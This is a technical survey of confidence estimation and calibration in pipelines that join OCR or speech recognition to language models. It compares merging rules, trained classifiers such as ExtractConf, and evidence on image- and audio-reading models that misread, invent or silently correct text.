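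GPT-4's new transcripts lowered the WER from 12.38% to 9.39% when the recognizer had been trained on the same kind of speech as the test. When the recognizer had been trained on financial speech, they lowered it only from 42.94% to 42.65%, and Llama 3's transcripts raised it to 49.12%. Tur and colleagues then ranked each new transcript against the original list, combining the recognizer's score with a language model's score. This lowered GPT-4's WERs to 9.32% and 40.84%.

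The ranking gave each new transcript the score of the recognizer's first choice, although the recognizer had never scored the new words against the recording. That score therefore can't measure confidence that the speaker said "niece". In a small trial, scoring new transcripts against the audio instead lowered the WER from 8.03% to 7.75%.

Lists are still of limited use with a much newer model. Parashar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the five best transcripts of meetings and dinner parties recorded from a distance. The model removed 6% of the word errors in the meetings and 5% in the dinner parties. Picking the best of the five transcripts each time would have removed more, but still only 28% and 27%. Asking the speaker to repeat doubtful phrases worked better than giving the model lists, removing up to 23% of the errors in the meetings when a synthetic voice gave the replies, because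 it provided new audio rather than more guesses about the original recording.

### A general warning

The cheapest option is to tell the model that the text may be wrong. Jung and Choi did this in their study of misheard Korean questions, by adding a note that the question came from a speech recognizer and "may contain typos or errors". It also asked the model to infer what the speaker had meant. Averaged over seven noise levels, the F1 scores were:

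| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.606 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 0.791 | 0.789 |

The note made almost no difference to the two larger models, and SOLAR did noticeably worse with it. When a well-formed question mentions the "first dynasty", the note doesn't identify "first" as the doubtful word or give "Qing" as the alternative. A model that acts on the warning may reinterpret words that were right.

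Like training a model to expect errors, a warning could at best correct its average overconfidence, whereas a mark can lower confidence in one total and leave it high for another. (Jung and Choi's note asked for a better guess, not for more caution, so their results don't show whether a warning could reduce overconfidence.)

### What accuracy can't show

No published test of marked text seems to measure the calibration of a language model's answers. Hernandez and colleagues measured errors in the corrected transcript, and Everson and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers. These measures could easily miss the main benefit of marking doubtful words, which would be better calibration.

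The best answer for the invoice total is 1,850 with or without the mark, so a test that counts only right answers would show no benefit from marking. But a model that used the mark properly would be less confident, and a system with a 90% confidence threshold would send the total to a person.

Models might well also ignore the marks or overreact to them. Llama needed training on 130,000 examples to use word scores, and GPT-3.5 needed a worked example before alternatives helped. Newer models may need less help, but even Gemini 3.8 Flash made poor use of its lists. The system in *Beyond Logprobs* avoids this problem. After a language model extracts values, the system matches each one to the OCR output and passes the OCR confidence to a separate classifier.

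## Can the two confidences be merged into one score?

Someone deciding whether to pay an invoice needs a single number, the chance that the answer matches the page. An OCR score of 0.7 and a language model's confidence of 0.98 each cover only one step. Either a fixed formula or a classifier trained on answers that people have already checked can combine them. Xia and colleagues point out that a score can change its meaning when one component passes it to another, and they list formal rules for combining scores as an open problem.

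### Minimum and product

The simplest rule takes the lower of the two scores. It makes sense when every step has to go right and one weak step usually explains a failure. But it ignores the higher score, so two doubtful steps look no worse than one.

Multiplying the two scores gives the chance that the text is right and the model answers correctly from it. This assumes the model's confidence is as reliable on badly printed pages as on clean ones. Multiplying also counts every misreading as a wrong answer, so the product is too low when the misread word doesn't affect the answer.

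The table compares both rules with the weighted sum over possible readings. Two of its examples are the invoice total and the book title from earlier. In the third, a model adds two figures, each with an OCR score of 0.8, and is 98% sure of its arithmetic.

| Question | Minimum | Product | Sum over readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice total | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Author of the book | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
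| Sum of two figures | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The values of 0.63 assume that the OCR errors in the two figures are independent. If the errors always occur together, for example because both figures are on the same smudged line, the chance that the answer is right rises to 0.78. If they never occur together, it falls to 0.59.

Taking the minimum score can work very well within one system. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses the lowest token probability in a field as the field's confidence, and the lowest field confidence as the page's. The field scores had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. When the system accepted only pages on which every field scored at least 0.99, 19 of the 2,702 accepted pages (0.7%) were wrong. The minimum suits this task because one wrong field makes the whole page wrong. The scores were also on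 the same scale, because they all came from one model that read the page directly.

Scores from two different systems may not be comparable. If an OCR engine rarely gives scores above 0.9 and a language model rarely gives scores below 0.95, taking the lower of the two nearly always returns the OCR score, and the model's confidence has no effect.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2022) tested multiplication on 338 Japanese invoices in *HYCEDIS*. They multiplied the OCR probability for a piece of text by the probability from a small neural network that labelled the text as a total, a date or another type of field. The product had an AUROC of only 0.69. Multiplication should suit this task, because a misread total always makes the extracted total wrong. The low AUROC therefore probably comes from the probabilities themselves, which no formula can make more informative.

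### Answering from several readings

The sum over readings handles both the invoice and the book correctly, but it needs the alternative readings and their probabilities. There can also be too many readings to try. A page with ten doubtful words and two candidates for each has 1,024 possible versions. A system can sample some of them instead:

1. It draws one version of the text, choosing each doubtful word according to the OCR probabilities.
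2. The language model answers from that version and gives a confidence.
3. The system repeats this many times.
4. For each answer, it adds up the confidence from every sample and divides by the number of samples.

With 100 samples of the invoice, about 70 would contain 1,850, and the merged confidence would be close to 0.69. With ten samples, five to nine might contain it, so the result would be much rougher. All the samples of the book title would lead to Dickens, so the confidence in that answer would stay at 0.95. The idea dates back to at least 2006, when Finkel and Manning proposed approximate Bayesian inference for chains of text-analysis tools (cited by Kotte, 2026, in *PASC*).

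Sampling from the recognizer's alternatives differs from asking a model the same question ten times, because the text changes between samples. It still fails if the right reading is not among the alternatives, or if the recognizer gives it almost no probability. It also fails when the recognizer drops a word, because there is then no position to sample. Each sample requires a separate model call.

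There seem to be no published figures on how well this calibrates a language model's answers. *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) combines the scores of Whisper and a language model earlier, while they produce the transcript. At each token, the language model's prediction gets more weight when Whisper is uncertain. This may improve the transcript, but it can also add fluent errors, and it doesn't produce a confidence score for an answer based on the transcript.

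### Learning the combination

A classifier can learn how much weight to give each signal. The signals don't have to be calibrated or on the same scale, and the classifier can learn to ignore a useless one. Training it requires answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, and it relies on future documents resembling the ones it was trained on.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed a system called HYCEDIS as an alternative to multiplying the two confidences. It combines the recognized characters with the raw scores of the OCR and labelling networks, and a separate component adds a number for how unusual the page looks. After training on 24,697 fields from 835 invoices, HYCEDIS reached an AUROC of 0.90 on other invoices from the same collection, compared with 0.69 for multiplication.

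On 68 invoices from another company, its AUROC fell to 0.62 and its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.30. The product did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.53. The unusual-page component, added for unfamiliar documents, improved the AUROC by less than two points. In training, the system had learned much more about one set of invoices than about misreadings in general.

### ExtractConf

The best-known merged score for large language models is probably ExtractConf, which *Beyond Logprobs* introduced in June 2026. It uses Amazon's Textract for OCR and has GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read each invoice twice with different prompts.

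One prompt, called Hunter, asks for a particular field, such as the due date. This pushes the model to supply a date even if the invoice has none. The other, called Mapper, asks the model to list the values it finds in the document, so it tends to miss inconspicuous fields. A due date that only Hunter returns is suspect, which repeating either prompt alone would not reveal. Comparing the two prompts may still miss an error if the model misreads the same digit with both.

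For each value, ExtractConf calculates 40 features:

- 14 summarize the token probabilities in the Hunter and Mapper outputs.
- 12 measure how well the value and its label match the OCR text.
- 2 measure whether Hunter and Mapper returned the same value.
- 7 describe the place on the page, including the distance between the places where Hunter and Mapper found the value, the sharpness of the image and Textract's confidence in the words nearby.
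- 5 record the type of field, such as a number or a date.

CatBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees, learned from 1,072 checked fields which combinations of features tend to accompany right values. The test used 267 other fields, of which GPT-4o had got 26.6% wrong:

| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
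| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier, OCR features only | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier, everything except Mapper | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| Classifier, all features | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Classifier, all features, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

At a threshold of 0.5, token probability and stated confidence accepted all 71 wrong values. Agreement among samples accepted about 62, judging by its published recall and F1. This threshold exaggerates the problem, because a stricter one would have rejected some of them. The merged score also has a far better AUROC.

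Merging improved the ranking but not the calibration. The full classifier had an ECE of 0.199, worse than the 0.075 for simple agreement. *Beyond Logprobs* fixed this with isotonic regression, which uses a separate set of checked fields to find the share of correct values at each score level, then replaces each score with that share without reversing the order. This cut the ECE to 0.034 and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

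Without retraining, the classifier then scored 828 fields from shop receipts, 88.6% of which were correct. Its AUROC was 0.858, so much of its ranking ability carried over. Its ECE was 0.237, and recalibration reduced this to 0.025. The recalibration used receipts that people had labelled, although the paper describes this as working without training on receipts. A company with a new type of document would need to check some answers before it could read the score as a probability. The paper also reports no results for token probability or agreement alone on receipts, so we can't tell how much the merged score added.

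### How much comes from the OCR?

Most of ExtractConf's advantage comes from training. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.705, while a classifier trained on token probabilities reached 0.880, closing more than three-quarters of the gap to the full system. The classifier had extra inputs, namely the field type and the probabilities from both prompts, but it used no OCR features.

OCR features alone reached an AUROC of 0.896, which the paper presents as evidence that errors come from the document rather than the model. With 71 wrong fields, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.016 can't support that conclusion. The 0.017 gain from adding Mapper is just as uncertain.

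The name "OCR features" is also misleading. The two most important features measure how many pieces of OCR text closely resemble the value that GPT-4o returned. The paper calls them OCR confidence, but they don't depend on Textract's confidence in the text. Only two of the 40 features use that confidence, and both are in the group that describes the place on the page. That group was the weakest on its own, with an AUROC of 0.814.

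If GPT-4o reads the page image, a match between its output and the OCR text is good evidence that the characters are correct, because two different systems found the same ones. If a model reads only the OCR text, a match shows only that it copied the text faithfully, so an invoice total that OCR misread as 1,850 would still match perfectly.

Some of the published results can't be right. The paper reports a higher accuracy at 80% coverage than even a perfect ranking could give, which is about 92% when 73.4% of the fields are right. It also reports an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.043, but with an AUROC of 0.928 and this error rate, the area can't be lower than about 0.053. The AUROCs themselves are plausible, and larger studies have found similar ones.

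### Larger tests

Jin and colleagues tested a merged score on invoices from the same public collection, but with more than 5,000 fields. Their classifier used 34 features, including image sharpness, the similarity between the value and the OCR text, and agreement with a second model. It also compared each value's position on the page with positions in up to 50 earlier documents of similar layout. Its AUROC was 0.91 on the invoices and ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across all three of their collections, far above that of the models' own confidence.

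When errors among accepted values were limited to 10%, the merged score allowed between 49% and 72% of fields to be accepted, instead of at most 7%. At a 5% limit, it allowed 28% of the invoice fields to be accepted.

Position helps the merged score catch text that was read correctly but taken from the wrong place. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the date of an order as 08/06/2020 with a stated confidence of 0.995. The right answer was 07/21/2020, and the model had given the printing date from the footer. It had read that date correctly, so an OCR engine would rightly have been confident in every character. The merged score was 0.083, because order dates rarely appear in the footer. Position helps less when the layout is new to the system.

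*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) is the closest study to the case of a language model reading OCR text. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts, and an automatic check counted 49.0% of them as right. The model's stated confidence alone was fairly good at separating right fields from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.845. Combining it with agreement among three samples and several measures of support in the text raised the AUROC to 0.871 in a logistic regression, and a classifier built from decision trees reached 0.925.

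One of these measures adjusts for values that match in more than one place. A value such as "2" appears in many places on a receipt, so finding it there proves little. Gurram divides the score for a match by the number of equally good matches, so a value that appears in four places gets a quarter of the score it would get if it appeared once.

Gurram's study did not use the OCR engine's confidence as a signal. Its merged score can therefore detect a value that Claude invented or took from an ambiguous place, but it provides little information about whether the OCR software misread a digit. Jin and colleagues also used agreement with the OCR text rather than the engine's scores. The large gains from merging are good evidence for checking answers against the source and other readings, but they provide little evidence about combining OCR confidence with answer confidence.

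Agreement can also serve as a rule without a trained classifier. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata*, a system that required agreement and applied some field-specific rules accepted 56.4% of the documents with a precision of 95.5%.

### A case where neither score worked

In *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open*, Pluzhnikov, Satpute and colleagues (2026) tested an OCR engine's own confidence and found it of little use. They used Mathpix, an OCR service for mathematics, to convert scanned volumes of short reviews of mathematical papers to text. They then gave a language model with 7 billion parameters this text and the title of one review, and the model had to copy out that review. It made errors on 18 of 478 test documents.

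Eight of the 18 errors were on pages with above-average OCR confidence, and only one of the ten documents on the pages with the lowest OCR confidence was wrong. Token probability seemed no better, because nearly all the probabilities were 1.0 whether the output was right or wrong. Fewer than five of the ten documents with the lowest token probabilities were wrong.

These numbers are too small to prove that the scores are useless. One error in ten is more than the overall rate of about 4%, though a single case means little. If four of the ten documents with the lowest token probability were wrong, that would be ten times the overall rate, and a low probability would be a useful warning, but the paper gives only the upper limit.

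Still, OCR confidence would probably do badly here, because few of the errors came from OCR. Pluzhnikov and colleagues analysed the 12 errors that remained when three models voted on each document, and traced only two to OCR formatting. In two others, the models confused reviews with nearly identical titles, which even a perfectly calibrated OCR score would not flag. In four, they invented text, and in four they included or left out details such as the author's name.

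The OCR score also covered a whole page, while ExtractConf's features describe one value and the area around it. Token probability had a different weakness. Training on 1,000 examples had taught the model to copy, and copying the next word is nearly always easy. The difficult decisions were where to start and stop copying, and averaging token probabilities over a long review hides them.

Matching worked in this study too. Pluzhnikov and colleagues searched the OCR text for the exact passage that the models had returned, ignoring spaces. In 433 of the 478 cases, either the search found the passage or the models had reported, correctly or not, that there was no review. Of these 433 outputs, 98.4% were right. The search rejected every output with invented text, but also many good ones, mostly because a model had removed details such as a page number from the middle of the text.

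The two studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. In both, comparing the output with the OCR text was valuable. *Beyond Logprobs* doesn't show that an engine's confidence flags errors well, and the zbMATH study shows only that a page-level score flags them poorly when most errors have other causes.

### Merged scores for speech translation

Speech translation offers a longer history of merging, because a recognizer and a translator both contribute errors to the same sentence. Le, Lecouteux and Besacier (2016), in *Automatic Quality Assessment for Speech Translation Using Joint ASR and MT Features*, used 6,693 recordings of French news sentences, translated into English. They predicted whether each translated word was good or bad, and averaged the F1 scores for good and bad words:

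| Signals | Weaker recognizer | Stronger recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer only | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Translator only | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Weighted product of the two scores | 53.0% | 48.5% |
| One classifier trained on all the signals | 60.3% | 59.2% |

Neither way of merging beat the translation signals alone, and the product was much worse. This is surprising because transcription errors did a lot of damage. The share of bad words was 18% when the translator worked from correct text and 37–39% when it worked from transcripts. (The reference translations were edited versions of the output from correct text, which exaggerates the difference.)

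The threshold was part of the problem, because Le and colleagues first called a word good if its score was at least 0.5, and the recognizer's and translator's scores behaved very differently around that point. In a second test with a threshold of 0.75, all the methods had an F1 of about 60% on bad words. On good words, the F1 was 61% for the translation signals, 66% for the joint classifier and 68% for the product. A merged score can therefore contain useful information that a badly chosen threshold hides.

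Out of 33 signals, the recognizer's probability for a word ranked 29th in usefulness with the weaker recognizer and 10th with the stronger one. Language signals, such as how common a sequence of words was, generally ranked higher. These systems are very old, but the result fits the weak word scores of the more recent recognizers described earlier.

Newer work often avoids merging by giving one estimator access to the audio. *SpeechQE* (2024) explains why a transcript can mislead an estimator that only reads text. If a recognizer transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and the translator translates "fifty" correctly, the transcript and the translation agree, so the estimator can miss the error. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) measured the effect of using transcripts on COMET, a widely used translation metric. When transcripts replaced the correct source text, COMET's agreement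 with human judgements fell from 32.8% to 27.8% for English to German and from 36.4% to 29.4% for English to Chinese.

*HydraQE* (2026) describes a single system that estimates translation quality from the speech itself. The system did better than speech recognizers followed by text-based estimators. These studies measure how well a score tracks translation quality, but they don't test a language model's confidence in an answer based on the translation.

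### Longer pipelines

Combining scores gets harder as the number of components grows. Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, used a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with a probability for each event given the ones it depends on. Their question-answering system had a planner, an evaluator of the search results and a generator that wrote the answer. In the network, a run succeeded only if all three components did, a strict rule much like multiplying their scores.

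They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano on 200 questions from each of two sets. On HotpotQA, where all three scores carried some information, the network's AUROC was 0.716 and 0.724, slightly above the generator's own 0.699 and 0.715. On StrategyQA, the planner and the evaluator did slightly worse than guessing. There the network's AUROC was below the generator's, and its ECE was almost 0.5. A strict rule has to use a bad upstream score, whereas a trained classifier can learn to disregard it. (The pipeline had no OCR or speech recognition.)

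### Guarantees for a whole pipeline

Conformal prediction offers more than a score because it gives a set of possible outputs that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. It uses checked examples to set the threshold for including an output in the set. For an OCR engine, the set might be 1,850 and 1,350, and the output is covered if either number is the one on the page.

Even if each stage of a pipeline meets a coverage guarantee, the whole pipeline may not. If each of three stages covers the right output 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all three do so only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. If the failures are related, the figure can range from 70%, when no two stages ever fail together, to 90%, when all three always fail together. The usual correction divides the allowed 10% failure rate equally among the stages, so each must reach 96.7% coverage. Joint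 coverage is then at least 90%, however the failures are related.

Kotte's proposed method, PASC, sets one threshold for the whole pipeline. It scores each stage, with higher scores for less plausible output, and keeps only the highest score for each checked example. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st-lowest of these scores. Keeping the highest score amounts to the minimum rule, since the least plausible stage has the lowest confidence, but PASC bases its threshold on how whole runs of the pipeline turned out.

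Kotte tried this on a pipeline that found names in news text, linked them to a database and classified them. With a target of 90%, joint coverage was 86.5% with separate thresholds, 93.4% with the usual correction and 96.4% with PASC. With a target of 80%, PASC reached only 76.6%. The guarantee assumes that the checked examples and the new ones come from the same source. That was probably not quite true here, because coverage at the name-finding stage rose from 86.0% to about 90% when Kotte shuffled the two sets together.

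A more serious problem is that "covered" does not mean correct in this experiment. Kotte calculated each stage's score from the probability of the label it had predicted, not the probability of the right label, so a stage that is confident and wrong counts as covered. Kotte reported 100% coverage for PASC on Twitter posts, which were unlike the news text used to set the threshold. The method could give a real guarantee if the scores came from the right outputs, but these figures don't measure how many final results were correct.

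Setting the threshold by checking final answers is simpler and avoids rejecting an answer over a misreading that doesn't matter. Gurram shows that even this is hard to do properly. Errors on the same receipt tend to occur together, so 1,000 fields provide only about as much information as 500 independent ones. Fitting a classifier and its threshold on the same fields is a more serious problem. In one test, this produced an error rate of 12.7% among accepted values, against a limit of 10%, and exceeded the limit in 95% of trials.

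When the threshold was set on separate data, the merged score accepted 31.8% of the fields with an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate varied between trials and exceeded the 10% limit in nearly half of them. A stricter method, which treats each receipt as one independent unit, never exceeded the limit, but it accepted only 6.0% of the fields on average and none in nearly half of the trials.

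Some of this caution may be unnecessary. Three people rechecked 149 of the values that the less strict method had accepted and found only two wrong. The automatic check had marked many correct values as errors, so the thresholds were tighter than necessary.

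## Do models that read the page or hear the audio directly know when they misread?

A model that takes the invoice as an image skips the OCR step that keeps 1,850 and discards 1,350. If the digit is smudged, the model can split its probability between the two totals, in effect summing over the possible readings itself. A model that takes audio can do the same when a word could be "fifteen" or "fifty".

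In exchange, the user loses the upstream score and the OCR text to compare the answer with, and has only the model's own confidence. That confidence combines doubt about the print with doubt about the question, and it can be high for a wrong reading if the misread text is plausible.

Some people use an image-reading model only to transcribe, then give the transcript to another language model. The image-reading model is then another upstream system, and the second model again receives plain text without confidence scores.

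### Invented text in accurate transcripts

Image-reading models often transcribe difficult pages much better than traditional OCR. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 17 systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The character error rates (CERs) included:

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
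| Qwen3.6, reasoning first | Image-reading model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen3.6 | Image-reading model | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Surya-OCR | Image-reading model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

On a typical page, Qwen3.6 with reasoning made less than a third as many character errors as docTR. But its mean error rate was slightly higher than docTR's because it failed badly on a few pages, for example by skipping large parts of the text or repeating itself.

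Other failures are harder to see. Some models added names to lists of people, or replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the print was clearly legible. Replacing a name barely changes the CER. Where the prompt could be adapted, it included instructions not to invent text and to mark unreadable passages. Most of the models shown still wrote plausible words for a region that contained nothing readable. The words differed between models, so comparing two models' output would have exposed the invention. Gardella and colleagues did not count these errors or measure confidence, so we can't tell how common the errors are or whether low token probabilities would have flagged them.

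Bourne (2024), in *Reading the unreadable*, found a similar gap between median and mean error on nineteenth-century English newspapers. Pixtral 12B, a 2024 model, had a median CER of 1% on two test sets, compared with 5% for Tesseract. But its mean CER on one of them was 27%, mainly because it sometimes repeated the same characters until it reached its length limit. The much larger Pixtral Large had the same median but a mean of 6%, and it didn't repeat characters in this way. Cutting long articles into shorter images also made severe failures less common.

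GOT, a smaller image-reading model, had the same problem. On an article from 1843, it repeated "Honsc of Commons agmist the bill now before Par-" for so long that it made 35 times as many errors as the article had characters. Such repetition is less dangerous than one invented name because a simple program can detect it. It is also fairly rare. In their study of old Greek and Arabic books, Karamolegkou and colleagues found it on 1.1% of the Greek pages read by one model, olmOCR, and never in the output of the two traditional engines.

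### Silent corrections

DeepSeek-OCR isn't the only image-reading model that changes perfectly clear text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, printed pages on which they had scrambled the letters inside some words, as in "prbolem". They then checked how often a system's mistakes on those words restored the original spelling:

| System | Scrambled words misread | Mistakes that restored the original word |
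|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% |

The paper describes the last column as a share of all scrambled words, but its categories leave out words that a system read correctly. Multiplying the two columns suggests that olmOCR silently corrected about 2.8% of the scrambled words and GPT-5.4-mini less than 1%. Silent correction is still a real problem, but these rates are much lower than 59%, and Gemini 3 Flash shows that a capable model can avoid it.

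The scrambled words also caused mistakes elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words on the clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled words. A model might therefore also misread ordinary words in an old document with unusual spellings. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and internal activations, but not confidence.

A model can learn to leave a gap instead of guessing at characters it can't read. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used images of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with some characters blurred or covered. Using reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL for copying every character a person could still recognize, including damaged ones, and writing a space for the rest. On 400 test examples, the trained model scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o,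 a 2024 model without this training.

A gap shows the next reader where text is missing, whereas a guess would likely be wrong but read fluently enough to go unnoticed. The damage in this test was artificial, though, and resembled the training examples, so a model that leaves a gap where a black bar covers the text may still guess at a faded digit.

### Confidence in answers about text in images

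Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, made the most direct test of whether image-reading models can tell when they have misread something. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B about text in documents, charts, street scenes and videos, then compared ways of deciding which answers to accept. Their main measure, abstention accuracy, is the share of decisions that were right, either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Averaged over four datasets, the results included:

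| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Copy of the model trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Classifiers on internal activations | 0.750 | 0.727 |

Rejecting every answer would have scored roughly 0.55, because both models got about half of the questions wrong. Using stated confidence to decide which answers to reject did only slightly better than that for Qwen, and did worse for Gemma, which nearly always reported high confidence.

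The best method ignores the model's output and uses the hidden states in each layer of its network:

1. The model answers as usual, and a program averages each layer's hidden states over the words of the answer.
2. For each layer, a small neural network learns from checked answers to predict whether an answer is right.
3. The program keeps the five layers whose networks do best on a separate set of answers.
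4. It accepts a new answer if most of these five networks predict that it is right.

This needs only one answer per question, so it takes less compute than sampling. But it requires checked answers for training, and access to hidden states that most commercial models don't provide.

On three of the four datasets, the middle layers (around 15 to 20 in Qwen and 20 to 30 in Gemma) gave the best predictions. Yao and colleagues argue that early layers mostly represent surface details, while training a model to follow instructions mainly alters the last layers and damages the confidence signal there. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly. On OCRBench v2, the most varied dataset, later layers worked about as well as middle ones, so the choice of layer may matter less with enough training data.

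The paper reports an average improvement of 7.6% over the best baseline, but its table shows smaller gains over the best alternative for each model, 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The published scores also imply that error rates differed between the trained and untrained methods on two of the datasets, so gaps this small deserve little weight.

Even with the best method, between 22% and 35% of the Qwen answers that the classifiers accepted were wrong, depending on the dataset. That error rate is too high for reading prescriptions, though it might be acceptable for searching photographs.

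### Moving to new images

The classifiers were much less impressive on images unlike their training data. When Yao and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other three, abstention accuracy averaged:

| Training data | Qwen, classifiers | Qwen, sample agreement | Gemma, classifiers | Gemma, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 0.668 | 0.631 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
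| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 0.537 | 0.680 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| HierText | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| EgoTextVQA | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.577 | 0.740 |

Sample agreement, which needs only a threshold, did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen with classifiers trained on OCRBench v2, which suggests that varied training data helps. Simpler classifiers based on the model's attention to the image transferred somewhat better than those based on hidden states.

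Classifiers trained on HierText did well, averaging 0.825, when the researchers covered or blurred text, asked about text that wasn't there, or put an expression of doubt before the model's answer. The researchers take this as evidence of a general signal of uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most answers about covered or nonexistent text are presumably wrong, so a classifier that rejected every answer would also score well.

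Hidden states may also be least informative about silent corrections. In a separate test with Qwen3-VL-4B, Lee and colleagues compared the last layer's activations for the scrambled and original versions of each word. The model restored the original spelling 20 times, and 19 of those cases were in the quarter of words whose two versions produced the most similar activations. If the activations are almost the same, a classifier has little to detect. The comparison used only the last layer, so earlier layers might still carry a signal.

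Another approach is to remove the image and check whether the model would still be likely to produce the same word. If so, it may have guessed the word. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this on the Greek books. It worked as expected for olmOCR: when the model misread a word as another real word, the error depended less on the image than its ordinary letter confusions did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these real-word errors depended on the image more than letter confusions did, so a rule tuned on olmOCR would fail on it.

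### When the image is too dark

Token probability can be much more informative than the number a model states, but it may fail when the image is very bad. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, damaged photographs of food and asked small models to name the dish. This is only side evidence for reading text. With strong glare, Qwen2-VL-2B got 13 of 100 answers wrong, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. (The paper reports even higher values for clean images, but they rest on a single wrong answer.)

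In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and token probability by 6. The AUROC of token probability dropped to 0.62. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model, which would make sense for scanned pages too.

Results on documents also vary. Token probability worked very well on the Bengali land records, but stated confidence and sample agreement did poorly on invoices. This is probably partly because the land-records model was trained on one narrow type of document.

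### Hearing the question directly

For speech, the fairest comparison of accuracy comes from the Korean study of misheard questions. Jung and Choi gave the same recordings to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes audio directly, and to Whisper followed by Qwen2.5-7B, the language model on which the audio model is based. The F1 scores were:

| Speech | Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Difference |
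|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.813 | 0.850 | +0.037 |
| +20 dB | 0.811 | 0.851 | +0.040 |
| +5 dB | 0.795 | 0.840 | +0.045 |
| −5 dB | 0.666 | 0.735 | +0.069 |
| −10 dB | 0.518 | 0.630 | +0.112 |

The audio model's advantage averaged 0.058 across all seven noise levels. Part of this advantage is unrelated to transcription, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.819 even when it received the correct written question, less than the audio model scored from clean speech. The audio model had further training after it branched off from Qwen2.5-7B and may be better at answering these questions.

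The widening gap is better evidence for listening directly. From clean speech to −10 dB, the audio model lost 26% of its F1 and the two-step system lost 36%. The audio model also corrected some single-character errors like the "first dynasty" one, probably because it could weigh the sound against the written passage. Jung and Choi call the comparison preliminary because it included only one audio model.

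### What happens when there is nothing to hear?

A model that relies on the audio should become much less confident when the recording is removed. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, removed the recordings from five sets of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, and tested four open models. Accuracy fell 17.8 points, from 57.7% to about 40%.

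The models became only slightly less certain. Disagreement among ten samples, measured as entropy, rose from about 0.54 to 0.67, whereas pure guessing among four options would give 1.39. Some of the remaining confidence was justified, since the models could still pick the right answer 40% of the time from the question and the options. Confidence also became less useful for identifying errors. The AUROC of the probability given to the chosen option fell by 0.108, from 0.740 to about 0.63.

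Asking the models to check their own answers hardly helped. When Grace and Wang asked them whether the audio supported the answer, the AUROC averaged about 0.60 with the recording and 0.52 without it, where 0.5 is chance. When they gave the models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to reconsider, accuracy didn't improve, and showing the score as a number lowered it by 10 to 12 points. Using the score to send answers to a person seems much safer than returning it to the model in a prompt.

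Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) tested three audio models in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, and their results seem to contradict Grace and Wang's on token probability. Measures based on token probability did worst on general questions, while agreement among samples did well, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 when they grouped answers by meaning. But the two studies calculated probability differently. Grace and Wang had the models begin with an option's letter and used that letter's probability. Kuan and colleagues used the probability of the whole response, which also depends on its length and wording.

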